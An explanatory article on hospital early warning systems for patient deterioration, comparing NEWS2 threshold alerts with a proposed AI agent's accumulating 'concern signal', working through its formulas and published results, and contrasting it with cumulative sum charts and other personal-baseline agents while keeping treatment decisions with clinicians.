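# Showing clinicians an AI agent's rising concern while leaving the decision to them

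## Threshold alerts, rising concern and the clinician's authority to decide

Clinical deterioration is the worsening of a hospital patient's condition towards cardiac arrest, emergency transfer to intensive care or death. Hospitals try to catch it early with warning systems, most of which alert staff only when a score reaches a fixed value. Some researchers propose instead that a clinical AI agent show staff how its concern about a patient has risen over time and leave them to decide what to do. Such an agent is a system, usually with a language model at its core, that gathers information and takes several steps on a clinical task without a prompt for each. Researchers have not yet established whether this display would improve clinicians' judgement, change only their trust in the system, or do neither.

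The two approaches can be compared using an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman who is two days out from a bowel operation, fully alert and breathing room air. Her nurse records four sets of observations over ten hours. The last column gives her total on NEWS2, the warning score that hospitals in England use for adults. The figures in brackets are the points for each reading under the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

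| Time | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Pulse | Temperature (°C) | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 18 (0) | 96% (0) | 124 (0) | 88 (0) | 37.4 (0) | 0 |
| 16:00 | 20 (0) | 95% (1) | 118 (0) | 96 (1) | 37.7 (0) | 2 |
| 20:00 | 22 (2) | 94% (1) | 112 (0) | 108 (1) | 37.9 (0) | 4 |
| 22:00 | 23 (2) | 94% (1) | 109 (1) | 110 (1) | 38.0 (0) | 5 |

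Suppose the ward's software issues a threshold alert, which appears only when a score crosses a fixed value, in this case 5. The nurse gets no alert at 16:00 or 20:00, then an urgent one at 22:00. The point that took the score over the threshold came from blood pressure, which had fallen from 112 to 109, a change small enough to be measurement noise. A trend display, which shows how a measurement or risk estimate has changed over time, would have shown her by 20:00 that the patient's breathing, pulse and blood pressure had all worsened twice in a row, though no single reading was alarming.

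An agent could add context by searching the fluid chart and the notes and finding that the patient has passed little urine since the afternoon and left her supper. It could also produce a concern signal, a continuous value that carries its past assessments forward, so that the nurse sees how the signal has built up. The word "concern" comes from nursing, but in an agent it names a computed quantity and implies no feeling. In *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent of this type, meant to show how long concern has been rising as well as when it crosses a threshold. They ran it on synthetic ward patients and did not test it with clinicians.

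### From score to rapid response team

An early warning score estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from vital signs and other data. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes a deliberately simple score, NEWS2, based on six measurements that staff would take anyway: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Each earns 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and new confusion alone earns 3. A patient who needs supplemental oxygen gets 2 more points, so the maximum is 20. The score is not for children under 16 or pregnant women, because their bodies respond differently to acute illness.

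The total then determines how often staff must take observations and whom they must tell. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires observations at least every four to six hours for a total of 1 to 4, and a registered nurse decides whether to do more. At 5, the nurse must inform the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment and repeat the observations at least hourly. At 7, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. In the invented case, the 22:00 readings exist only because the nurse chose to come back early. On the minimum schedule, the next set was due between midnight and 02:00.

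Escalation means calling for more senior or more specialised help. In many hospitals the call goes to a rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a team of an intensive care doctor, an intensive care nurse and a medical doctor. Any member of the clinical staff, including physiotherapists and social workers, could call the team.

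Thresholds also guide how soon patients are treated. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, uses NEWS2 to grade the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, a patient with suspected sepsis and a score of 7 or more should get intravenous antibiotics within an hour, while clinicians can take up to three hours for tests if the score is 5 or 6.

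### Why the alarms are so often false

Serious deterioration is rare on any given shift. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, followed two medical and two surgical units and counted 169 outcome events in 31,159 patient-shifts, or about one in 184. Suppose a warning system on those units caught 80% of the events and gave no warning on 90% of the uneventful shifts. In 10,000 patient-shifts, it would catch 43 of the 54 events and raise about 995 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, would be roughly 4%.

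Moving the threshold reduces either missed deterioration or false alarms but increases the other. The first version of NEWS treated a single extreme reading (3 points on any one measurement) as equal to a total score of 5. The Royal College of Physicians' full report on the revised score (2017) cites an analysis in which escalating on such readings raised workload by 40% and the detection of bad outcomes by 3%. The revision therefore ranked a single extreme reading below a total of 5.

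When false alarms are frequent, staff stop responding properly. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2020) defines alert fatigue as an inadequate response to alerts caused by their frequency and the burden they add. Two Duke University hospitals in the United States attached pop-up notices to the original NEWS. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026), the system produced 175,357 notices, with more than 100 in a day for some patients, and nurses ignored 86% of them. The hospitals found no clear change in intensive care transfers or deaths. The hazard ratios were 0.94 and 0.90, and both confidence intervals included 1, so a small benefit remains possible.

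Nurses are selective about which alerts they escalate, though. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined 35,991 sets of observations from evenings, nights and weekends on the respiratory wards of a Nottingham hospital trust, where experienced nurses filter the alerts before a doctor sees them. A quarter of the sets scored 5 or more, and only 6.5% of those led to an urgent medical review. Such a low rate can be reasonable, because a patient who stays at 6 all night, with hourly observations, generates a dozen qualifying sets but may need only one visit. Some patients also had a plan in place, or no further treatment to receive. The sample also overrepresented sicker patients, since every patient in it had already prompted at least one task for deterioration.

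NEWS2 gives 2 points for supplemental oxygen however much the patient needs. Among patients on the highest oxygen levels, Gonem and colleagues found that staff escalated 16.0% of observation sets when the requirement had just risen and 4.7% when it was stable. Staff were responding to the direction of change, which the total score leaves out. The Royal College of Physicians later accepted that direction matters for COVID-19. In the COVID-19 guidance in *The National Early Warning Score*, it asks staff to escalate on any increase in oxygen requirement, because the score may barely change.

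About 15% of the Nottingham escalations came at scores below 5. These led to a change of treatment more often than escalations at exactly 5, which did so only 38% of the time. Gonem and colleagues suspect that nurses who call at exactly 5 are often following the protocol, while those who call at lower scores are concerned about the patient. They can't tell from their data, because nobody recorded why each nurse called.

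### Nurses' worry

Many rapid response systems already let staff call because they are worried about a patient, even if no numerical threshold has been crossed. The criteria in *Circadian pattern of activation of the medical emergency team* include a pulse above 130, a systolic pressure below 90, more than 30 breaths a minute, and "staff member is worried". The invented patient meets none of these numerical limits, even at 22:00, but her nurse could still call out of worry.

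Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies from general wards and extracted 170 descriptions of what lay behind nurses' worry, which they merged into 37 signs and grouped under ten indicators. Four indicators are closely related to vital signs: changes in breathing, circulation, temperature and mental state. Others, such as agitation, pain, a recovery that is not going as expected, and a patient who reports feeling unwell, do not appear on any scoring chart. The last two are a nurse's impression that the patient does not look right and a nurse's knowing that something is wrong without having a reason. Several of the studies reported that nurses worried before vital signs worsened.

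The evidence on nurses' worry is retrospective, as Douw and colleagues acknowledge, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to reproduce that worry in software. Researchers mostly asked nurses about patients who had already deteriorated, or analysed calls that nurses had already made. The data include few worries about patients who did not go on to deteriorate, so readers cannot calculate the positive predictive value of worry from the review. Romero-Brufau and colleagues used a better design for estimating it, in which nurses rated each patient's potential to deteriorate on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, before anyone knew the outcome.

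It is also unclear how many calls are prompted by worry. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, cite a hospital where worry prompted nearly a quarter of calls. Silva, Saraiva and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Emergency Team*, attribute 31.1% of inpatient calls at a Portuguese hospital to staff concern. The figure in *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service* is 3.8%, but it counts only patients whose first call had "serious concern" as its sole criterion. It may therefore miss some calls prompted by worry, because a nurse who is worried about a patient with low blood pressure may tick only "low blood pressure".

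Nurses' worry also shows up in the record, because they check on a patient more often when something concerns them. The early warning system CONCERN uses this pattern as data. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tested the idea on American intensive care records, predicting death or cardiac arrest twelve hours ahead. A vital-sign score alone had a positive predictive value of 12%, the frequency of nurses' charting alone 19%, and the two together 26%, so about three in four positive predictions were wrong even when the two were combined.

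Worry is a useful precedent because it brings a team to the bedside but leaves the treatment decision to them. The Royal College of Physicians holds that a professional's concern should always override the score when they think escalation is necessary, so on paper the override can only lead to more care. Even with the right to call, many nurses in a study reported by Byrne and colleagues did not summon the team when they were worried and knew that the patient met the criteria. Local workplace culture strongly influenced what they did.

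### Four things a system can show

A warning system can show a patient's current risk, whether that risk is rising or falling, how long it has been high, and how uncertain the estimate is. Designers often bundle these together, and a single number on a screen rarely shows more than the current risk.

A system can show current risk as a score or as a probability. A NEWS2 total of 4 ranks a patient as higher risk than a total of 2, but it does not give the probability of deterioration. If a system instead displays "20% risk in the next day", clinicians can ask whether that figure is calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 patients who get it deteriorate within a day. The agent that Subaharan and colleagues built reports a value between 0 and 1, but they intend it as a smooth signal and not as a calibrated risk, so a reading of 0.6 does not mean a 60% probability.

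Direction distinguishes the woman whose score has climbed from 0 to 4 since midday from the man with chronic lung disease who has scored 4 all week. Duration distinguishes a patient whose score has been rising for eight hours from one whose score has been rising for twenty minutes after a walk to the bathroom. But to display duration, somebody must choose the score at which risk counts as "raised", which reintroduces a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the invented patient's risk has been raised since 16:00; with a threshold of 3, it has been raised only since 20:00.

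The system's certainty depends partly on its data. An estimate of 20% from a full set of readings taken ten minutes ago deserves more weight than the same estimate from a six-hour-old set with no blood pressure. A NEWS2 total looks the same in both cases once someone has filled in the missing values.

### Four degrees of involvement

The other choice is what the system does with its estimate. At 20:00, an agent might inform, by showing that concern has been rising since the afternoon. It might also recommend that the nurse call the surgical doctor. It might act unless stopped, by paging the doctor in ten minutes if nobody cancels. Or it might act alone, by paging the doctor and ordering blood tests without waiting for anyone.

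Decision authority is the right and the practical power to choose what is done for the patient. In the first two arrangements, the clinician keeps it, at least formally. In the third, she keeps it only if she sees the message within ten minutes, and on a busy ward she may not. Human oversight means that a person monitors a system and has the knowledge, time and power to question or overrule it, and a cancel button provides only part of that. Recommendations also carry a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it oneself.

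How involved a system is in a decision is separate from whether it interrupts the clinician. A pop-up may only give information, while a line in the record may recommend a drug. A passive display puts information where clinicians can see it without interrupting them or requiring a response. In the review by Lee and colleagues, 22 of 44 deployed prediction models used passive displays and 18 used interruptive alerts. Eleven of the reports on interruptive alerts mentioned alert fatigue, as did three of those on passive displays, but these counts don't measure how much fatigue occurred. One of the reviewed studies also blamed its passive display for low use of the model.

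### Better judgement and more trust

Byrne and colleagues adopt a definition of clinical judgement as reasoning from all the available data to a clinical conclusion. Researchers can measure its quality by comparing a clinician's conclusions with patient outcomes or an expert panel's verdict. They can check whether she escalated care for the patients who later deteriorated and not for the others, how early she did so, and whether her own probability estimates were calibrated. A display should improve these results compared with similar cases in which clinicians do not have it.

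Trust is a clinician's willingness to rely on the system. Researchers measure it directly with questionnaires and, in experiments, also infer it from behaviour, such as how often clinicians follow the system's advice or how far they shift their own estimate towards the system's after seeing it. None of these measures shows whether the clinician was right to follow the advice.

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so a clinician can agree with a system more often without relying on it appropriately. In a made-up example, a clinician makes 100 decisions about whether to escalate and gets 75 right on her own, while a system gets 80 right. She is right in 63 of the 80 cases where the system is right and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. If she then sees its output and always follows it, her agreement with it rises from 71 cases to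 100, and her accuracy rises from 75 to 80. But she now gets wrong the 12 cases in which she would have been right and the system wrong, and catching such errors is the reason for having a clinician in the loop. If the system had got only 70 right, always following it would have lowered her accuracy to 70. An experiment can detect appropriate reliance only if it includes cases where the system errs and reports them separately.

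## How an agent can compute a concern signal that builds over time

A concern signal needs one rule for scoring the patient's current state and another for combining that score with earlier ones. Subaharan and colleagues kept the scoring rule fixed in their ward agent and compared three ways of combining scores. Both rules are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows that accumulation can smooth the signal without making the warning earlier.

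A formula computes the concern, and fixed cut-offs determine the action. The language model, which has 7 billion parameters, then writes a clinical note to match, so it has no effect on the concern values. *VitalAgent* (2026) describes a similar design for wearable heart monitors. Fixed rules screen for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the language model judges how urgent an alert is but cannot suppress it.

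### Scoring a single hour

Every hour the agent receives the patient's vital signs, mental status and urine output. A formula called an encoder turns these readings into three values between 0 and 1. Stability (S) starts at 1 and falls as vital signs leave their acceptable ranges. Urgency (U) starts at 0 and rises with the same abnormalities, in slightly different proportions. Control margin (C) starts at 1 and falls when the patient's mental state is abnormal or she passes little urine. Subaharan and colleagues treat both as signs that she has less reserve and that waiting is riskier. The encoder has no memory of earlier readings, so identical readings always get identical values.

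The concern signal, which they call escalation pressure (E), is a weighted sum:

E = 0.4 × (1 − S) + 0.4 × U + 0.2 × (1 − C)

The agent selects conservative management when the pressure is below 0.4, selects heightened vigilance from 0.4, and escalates at 0.6. Because the formula only adds, each abnormality contributes a fixed amount to the pressure, shown in the last column below. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat.

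| Abnormality | Stability | Urgency | Control margin | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 75 mmHg | −0.3 | +0.4 | | +0.28 |
| Oxygen saturation below 94% | −0.3 | +0.3 | | +0.24 |
| More than 22 breaths per minute | −0.2 | +0.2 | | +0.16 |
| Temperature 38.3 °C or higher | −0.2 | +0.1 | | +0.12 |
| Abnormal mental status | | | −0.4 | +0.08 |
| Reduced urine output | | | −0.4 | +0.08 |

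The encoder is therefore a small early warning score with yes-or-no items, and it is coarser than NEWS2 in most respects. For example, a mean arterial pressure of 50 mmHg adds the same 0.28 as a pressure of 74 mmHg. Subaharan and colleagues list stricter limits for severe cases, a pressure below 70 mmHg and a saturation below 92%, but their printed formulas don't use them.

The woman whose NEWS2 total climbed from 0 to 5 over ten hours scores low on this scale. At 20:00, when her breathing, pulse and blood pressure had all worsened twice in a row, her pressure is 0.08, all of it from her urine output. At 22:00, when her breathing rate of 23 is over the limit and her urine output is low, it is 0.24, provided her mean arterial pressure has stayed above 75. Subaharan and colleagues wanted to replace threshold-driven behaviour, but they built their signal from six thresholds, so the encoder ignores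 any drift that stays inside a limit. It also ignores pulse entirely, and no later step can recover the information it drops.

### Three ways to carry the score forward

The stateless agent uses each hour's S, U and C as they come and forgets them an hour later.

The smoothing agent, which Subaharan and colleagues call first-order, applies exponential smoothing to each of the three values:

new state = 0.3 × this hour's value + 0.7 × old state

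Each reading enters with a weight of 0.3 and loses 30% of its remaining weight every hour, so about half its influence is gone after two hours. The state moves only part of the way towards each new reading.

The momentum agent, which they call second-order, also keeps a velocity, a record of how fast the state has been moving. It takes three steps each hour:

target = a × this hour's value + (1 − a) × old state

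new velocity = 0.6 × (target − old state) + 0.4 × old velocity

new state = target + new velocity, kept between 0 and 1

The coefficient *a* is either 0.4 or 0.15. The two values are meant to make concern rise quickly after bad news and fall slowly after good news, because a clinician would rather stay worried through a brief improvement than relax too early. Engineers call this kind of dependence on the past hysteresis.

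The momentum idea comes from work on the moods of chatbots. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) gave a chatbot a numerical mood and ran it through a scripted 25-turn conversation that became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. With moderate momentum, the mood recovered at turn 14 in all five runs. With very high momentum, it did not recover before the conversation ended. Subaharan concluded that the momentum did not anticipate recovery, because the mood turned only when the conversation did. With too much momentum, a concern signal would stay high long after the patient is better.

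### One patient, hour by hour

Take a patient who collects abnormalities one at a time. She is normal in the first hour, then breathes fast, then also has a fever, then low oxygen, then low blood pressure. From the sixth hour her urine output falls as well. The published formulas give these pressures:

| Hour | New finding | Stateless | Smoothing | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
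| 2 | Fast breathing | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Fever | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 4 | Low oxygen | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 5 | Low blood pressure | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 6 | Reduced urine output | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 7 | None | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Hour 3 shows how the momentum agent works. The raw pressure is 0.28 and the stored pressure is 0.10, so the target is 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.17. That is a rise of 0.07. The velocity left over from hour 2 is 0.04, so the new velocity is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 0.06. Adding it to the target gives 0.23. (The agent really does this for S, U and C separately, but while all three share one coefficient and none reaches its limit, the result is the same.)

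The stateless and momentum agents both move to heightened vigilance at hour 4 and escalate at hour 5. The smoothing agent escalates at hour 7. Until then, the momentum agent's pressure is never above the stateless agent's, so a clinician watching its curve would have seen concern rise more gently and no sooner. Momentum can carry the signal slightly past the raw value, by about 6% after a sudden step.

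Clinicians also don't need an accumulator to see how long concern about this patient has been rising. A plot of the stateless values would show 0.16, 0.28, 0.52 and 0.80 in a row. A trend display of any stateless score already conveys duration because it includes the earlier values.

Accumulation does help with noise. Suppose a healthy patient's oxygen probe slips in the same hour that her blood pressure cuff misreads. The stateless agent's pressure jumps from 0 to 0.52, and it calls for heightened vigilance. The momentum agent's pressure reaches 0.33 and the smoothing agent's 0.16, and neither changes its action. But accumulation also delays the response to a real collapse, because the formulas treat false and real readings the same way. If all four vital signs become abnormal at once and stay that way, the stateless agent escalates immediately, the momentum agent an hour later and the smoothing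 agent three hours later.

Another weakness is that these filters discount old readings as fast as new ones arrive, so their output follows the patient's current state with a delay instead of building up. Subaharan and colleagues write that escalation happens when several abnormalities coincide or when deterioration is sustained, but their formulas don't escalate for sustained deterioration alone. If a patient's only abnormalities are low blood pressure and low oxygen, her raw pressure is 0.52. The smoothing agent climbs towards 0.52 and stops there, while the momentum agent peaks at about 0.55 and settles back. Neither reaches 0.6, even if she stays like this for a week.

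### What happens when the patient improves

The rule meant to make the momentum agent slow to relax has a problem as printed. The agent uses the fast coefficient, 0.4, whenever any of the three current values is lower than its stored counterpart, and the slow one, 0.15, otherwise. That would work if all three values fell as a patient got worse, but only stability and control margin fall, while urgency rises. The agent therefore uses 0.4 both when a patient worsens, because her stability drops below its stored value, and when she improves, because her urgency does. The slow coefficient applies in only a few situations, for instance when her urine output recovers and nothing else changes. Applying the rule to each value separately would not fix the problem, because urgency would then rise slowly and fall quickly.

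If the patient in the table had entirely normal readings at hours 8 and 9, the momentum agent's pressure would fall from 0.88 to 0.33 and then to 0.04 under the printed rule. The first normal set of readings would be enough to move it from escalation to conservative management. The smoothing agent's pressure would fall only from 0.65 to 0.45 and then to 0.32, even though that agent has no rule to slow its response to improvement. If the momentum agent used 0.15 for improvement, as its designers intended, its pressure would fall from 0.88 to 0.68 and then to 0.50.

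The software may well differ from the printed formula, because Subaharan and colleagues describe curves that stay high through short reversals, as the intended rule would produce. If a hospital built the agent from the printed formula, its curves would not stay high through short reversals, which would be unsafe.

### The published results

Subaharan and colleagues ran the three agents on the same synthetic patients and measured three things. Unease lead time is the number of hours between the first pressure above 0.3 and escalation. Unease area is the sum of the hourly pressures before escalation. Escalation jerk is the largest change in pressure from one hour to the next. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

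| Agent | Lead time (hours) | Area | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 2.50 (2.17) | 0.92 (0.93) | 0.38 (0.30) |
| Smoothing | 2.00 (0.00) | 1.31 (0.72) | 0.13 (0.09) |
| Momentum | 2.33 (1.21) | 1.04 (0.72) | 0.22 (0.19) |

The paper introduces lead time as a measure of anticipatory signalling and describes the momentum agent's curves as anticipatory. Yet the stateless agent, which has no memory, has the longest mean lead time. The paper attributes this to delayed escalation after a long period of low concern. That may be right, but then a long lead time can be good or bad, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

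The worked example has the same problem. The stateless and momentum agents first exceed 0.3 at hour 4 and escalate at hour 5, a lead time of one hour. The smoothing agent first exceeds 0.3 at hour 5 and escalates at hour 7, a lead time of two hours. It scores better even though it reaches both points later, so a slow filter can lengthen its lead time simply by reacting late.

The differences may also rest on very few patients. The paper does not give the number of trajectories, but lead times come in whole hours, and the published figures are consistent with six escalations per agent. For example, lead times of 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 hours have a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 1.21. If each agent did escalate six times, lead times totaled 15 hours for the stateless agent and 14 for the momentum agent, a difference equivalent to one hour in one synthetic patient.

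The jerk result is solid but close to a mathematical necessity, since averaging a signal with its own past shrinks its jumps. By that measure, plain smoothing is best. Momentum hardly helps in the worked example, where the largest hourly jump is 0.28 for the stateless agent, 0.27 for the momentum agent and 0.17 for the smoothing agent. Area is harder to interpret. Subaharan and colleagues define it as a measure of prolonged hesitation, which suggests that less is better, and the stateless agent has the least. They favour the momentum agent because it strikes a balance. It does come in the middle on all three measures, but that is an advantage only if someone has established what the right amount is.

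The team defined a window of acceptable escalation times for each patient and classed escalations as early, late or within it. How often each agent escalated within the window would have been more direct evidence of clinical value, but the summary of results does not include it. The team states that its findings concern how readable the escalation behaviour is over time, not whether the decisions are clinically correct.

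Even the claim about readability is untested, because no clinician read the curves. Another language model, DeepSeek, generated the patients as sequences of hourly observations, and the team then added random disturbances, so the pattern of deterioration came from the model rather than from real surgical patients. The team chose the encoder's weights and the filters' coefficients by hand and did not tune them. Subaharan and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and say the next step is to use real patient records with escalation times marked by experts.

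### Older methods with known error rates

Statisticians have had methods for accumulating weak evidence over time since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for factory inspection. E. S. Page published another, the cumulative sum chart, in 1954. Both methods include a way to work out from the threshold how often the alarm will be wrong, but the ward agent has no such calculation.

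The cumulative sum chart keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this reading − allowance)

The allowance is a value a little above what a stable patient usually shows. Readings above it raise the total, readings below it lower the total towards zero, and an alarm goes off when the total passes a limit. The total does not fade by itself, so readings that stay even slightly above the allowance eventually trigger the alarm. This example uses the stateless pressures from the ward agent, with an allowance of 0.2 and a limit of 0.9 (both invented for illustration). The patient who stays at 0.52, whom the smoothing and momentum agents never escalate, adds 0.32 every hour and triggers the alarm in the third. A patient with only a fever and fast breathing adds 0.08 an hour and triggers it in the twelfth. The slipped probe and misread cuff raise the total to 0.32, but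 it returns to zero over the next two hours. For the patient in the hourly table, the alarm comes at hour 5, the same as for the stateless agent.

Wald's test supplies the error rates. It compares two hypotheses, here that the patient is stable and that she is deteriorating, and asks how much more likely each reading is under one than under the other. Let p0 be the probability of an abnormal reading in a stable patient and p1 the probability in a deteriorating one. Each reading then adds a score:

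abnormal reading: ln(p1 / p0)

normal reading: ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))

Testing continues until the sum crosses one of two boundaries. If α is the acceptable chance of calling a stable patient deteriorating, and β the acceptable chance of calling a deteriorating patient stable, the boundaries are approximately:

declare deterioration at ln((1 − β) / α)

declare stability at ln(β / (1 − α))

Suppose stable patients have an abnormal reading in 10% of hours and deteriorating patients in 70%. An abnormal reading then adds 1.95 to the running total, and a normal one subtracts 1.10. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the boundaries are 4.50 and −2.29. Three abnormal readings in a row are enough to declare deterioration, and three normal ones to declare stability. A mixed run takes longer, because the test continues until the total crosses a boundary.

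Ward staff cannot stop watching a patient once they have declared her stable, since she may start to deteriorate an hour later. The cumulative sum chart allows for this by adding up the same scores but never letting the total fall below zero. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives this version for monitoring surgeons' results. Monitoring that never ends will eventually produce a false alarm, so statisticians describe the chart by its average run length, the mean number of observations before it signals. They want this to be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) covers how to compute such figures for the chart and Wald's test together.

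A standard result is that a limit of h gives a stable patient an average of at least e^h readings between false alarms. With h set to 7, that is about 1,100 hourly readings, or 46 days. On a ward of 24 patients, it means no more than about one false alarm every two days. With the probabilities above, the chart would need at least four abnormal readings to signal and would take about seven hours on average once deterioration began. A hospital could use these figures to decide before installation whether the chart's performance was acceptable, which it could not do with a cut-off of 0.6 on an uncalibrated pressure.

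The guarantees depend on assumptions that often fail on wards. Someone must know the two probabilities, and each reading must be independent of the last, given the patient's state. A probe that has slipped at 14:00 will probably still be loose at 15:00, so the chart will count one fault as two pieces of evidence. Normal readings also differ between patients. A man with chronic lung disease may spend his whole admission below 94% oxygen saturation, and a chart that uses the same allowance for every patient would signal for him every day.

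One option is to fit the chart to each patient. *Home-Based Connected Devices Combined With Statistical Process Control* describes a pilot study in cystic fibrosis, a disease with repeated lung flare-ups. The researchers drew a separate chart for each of a patient's measurements and set its limits from that patient's stable periods over three months. If a chart sent too many unjustified alerts, the clinical team could help change its limits, so the error rate again depended partly on human judgement. *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring* applied a similar chart to heart failure, comparing electrical measurements of fluid in the chest with the patient's own moving average. The chart produced 287 alert episodes, compared with 556 for a rule based on body weight, although the two methods also used different measurements.

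### Agents that compare patients with themselves

Some language-model agents from 2026 also use a personal baseline and add a model's interpretation. *RealICU* (2026) includes an intensive-care agent instructed to identify how a patient differs from the average patient, and whether her physiology is changing differently from what her illness and treatment would predict. Its memory is a set of written hypotheses about the patient, rather than a number, and it revises them after each episode. By contrast, the remote-monitoring agent in *From Days to Minutes* (2026) triages individual readings against the patient's clinical context, at $0.34 a reading.

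*CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the best-tested of the agents with a personal baseline, though it tracks mental health over weeks. It used data that sensors had collected in the background on activity, sleep, location and phone use, together with people's weekly reports of their own symptoms. The system summarises the latest seven days and compares them with two baselines for the same person. The recent baseline is the 28 days before that week, and the stable baseline is all earlier sensor history, excluding periods when the person reported raised stress, depression or anxiety. Using both lets the system distinguish a change since the previous month from a departure from the person's usual healthy state.

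Four agents then assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep separately, and another agent combines their assessments. Each of the four stores its assessment and, when the outcome is known two weeks later, adds a reflection on what it got right and wrong. For its next assessment, it is given its three most recent completed ones. Koh and colleagues tested the system on 74 college students by having it predict whether each person's state would be high or low two weeks later. They compared it with a persistence rule, which predicts that nothing will change.

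CHORAL's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high and low states, was 0.673. Overall, it did no better than the persistence rule, which assumes that the next state will match the current one and scored 0.672. The two made different mistakes, though. The persistence rule can never predict a change, so it missed all 295 cases in which someone went from low to high. CHORAL caught 118 of them (40%), but it also raised false alerts in 14.4% of the cases that stayed low. Because far more cases stayed low than went high, only 29% of its alerts were right, with about 295 false alerts alongside the 118 correct ones.

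Carrying past assessments forward seemed to help. When Koh and colleagues removed the agents' memory, the share of worsening cases caught fell from 40% to 35%, and alert precision fell from 29% to 25%. The memory includes both past assessments and feedback on past errors, so the comparison does not show which of them matters.

CHORAL, unlike the ward agent, was tested with clinicians. Twenty-two who worked in psychiatry each reviewed two cases with it and two with a simpler version in which one agent did everything at once. On a seven-point scale, they rated CHORAL higher for showing alternative interpretations (5.41 against 4.25) and for giving them grounds to challenge the system (5.07 against 4.45). They saw little difference in how well the two versions helped them set priorities. Several said they would not read the full reasoning during a visit and wanted to see only where the agents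 disagreed, what had changed and what remained unresolved. The comparison covered the clinicians' opinions of usefulness but not their own predictions, so they may have felt better equipped without making better judgments.

### How much trends add to prediction

All of these designs assume that a patient's past readings contain information that the current ones lack. For ward patients, the evidence supports this, but the gains are often small. *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* (Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues, 2019) screened 7,366 references and found only two studies that met its criteria. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low for one and very low for the other.

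The larger study, *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration* (Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, 2016), covers 269,999 admissions to five hospitals in Illinois. Churpek and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case of deterioration gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. For each vital sign separately, they combined the current value with different summaries of its history.

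The slope of the last six values helped most, raising the AUC by 0.013 on average. Adding the change since the previous reading lowered the AUC by 0.002, presumably because the difference between two noisy readings is even noisier. Breathing rate was the best single predictor, with an AUC of 0.70, and adding its highest earlier value raised that to 0.73. Churpek and colleagues also tried exponential smoothing, the method the smoothing agent uses. For systolic blood pressure, smoothing left the AUC at 0.61, while the slope raised it to 0.64. Smoothing didn't improve the AUC for temperature either. These figures are for single vital signs, not a combined pressure, but they give no reason to think that smoothing is the best way to use past readings.

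Scores that combine several kinds of history do better. In *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022) built a score from 38 features, including the change since the last reading, the average and spread of the last five, and whether an abnormal value was improving or worsening. Its AUC for predicting death or intensive care admission within a day was 0.906, compared with 0.857 for NEWS2. The clearest benefit was fewer false alarms. When both scores caught 88% of events that needed urgent treatment within four hours, NEWS2 gave a false alarm on 43% of observation sets and the new score on 29%. The new score also records oxygen treatment in six levels, compared with two in NEWS2, so trends don't account for all of the improvement.

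When Gonem and colleagues fitted that score to the events that needed urgent treatment, a fast pulse counted for less if the patient's pulse had been fast for some time, and low blood pressure counted for less if the patient's pressure was usually low. A long-lasting abnormality may be the patient's normal state, or one that staff have already treated. In the ward agent's filters, by contrast, an abnormality adds more to the signal the longer it lasts, up to its full weight. A single accumulated number therefore mixes the direction in which a vital sign is moving with how long it has been abnormal.

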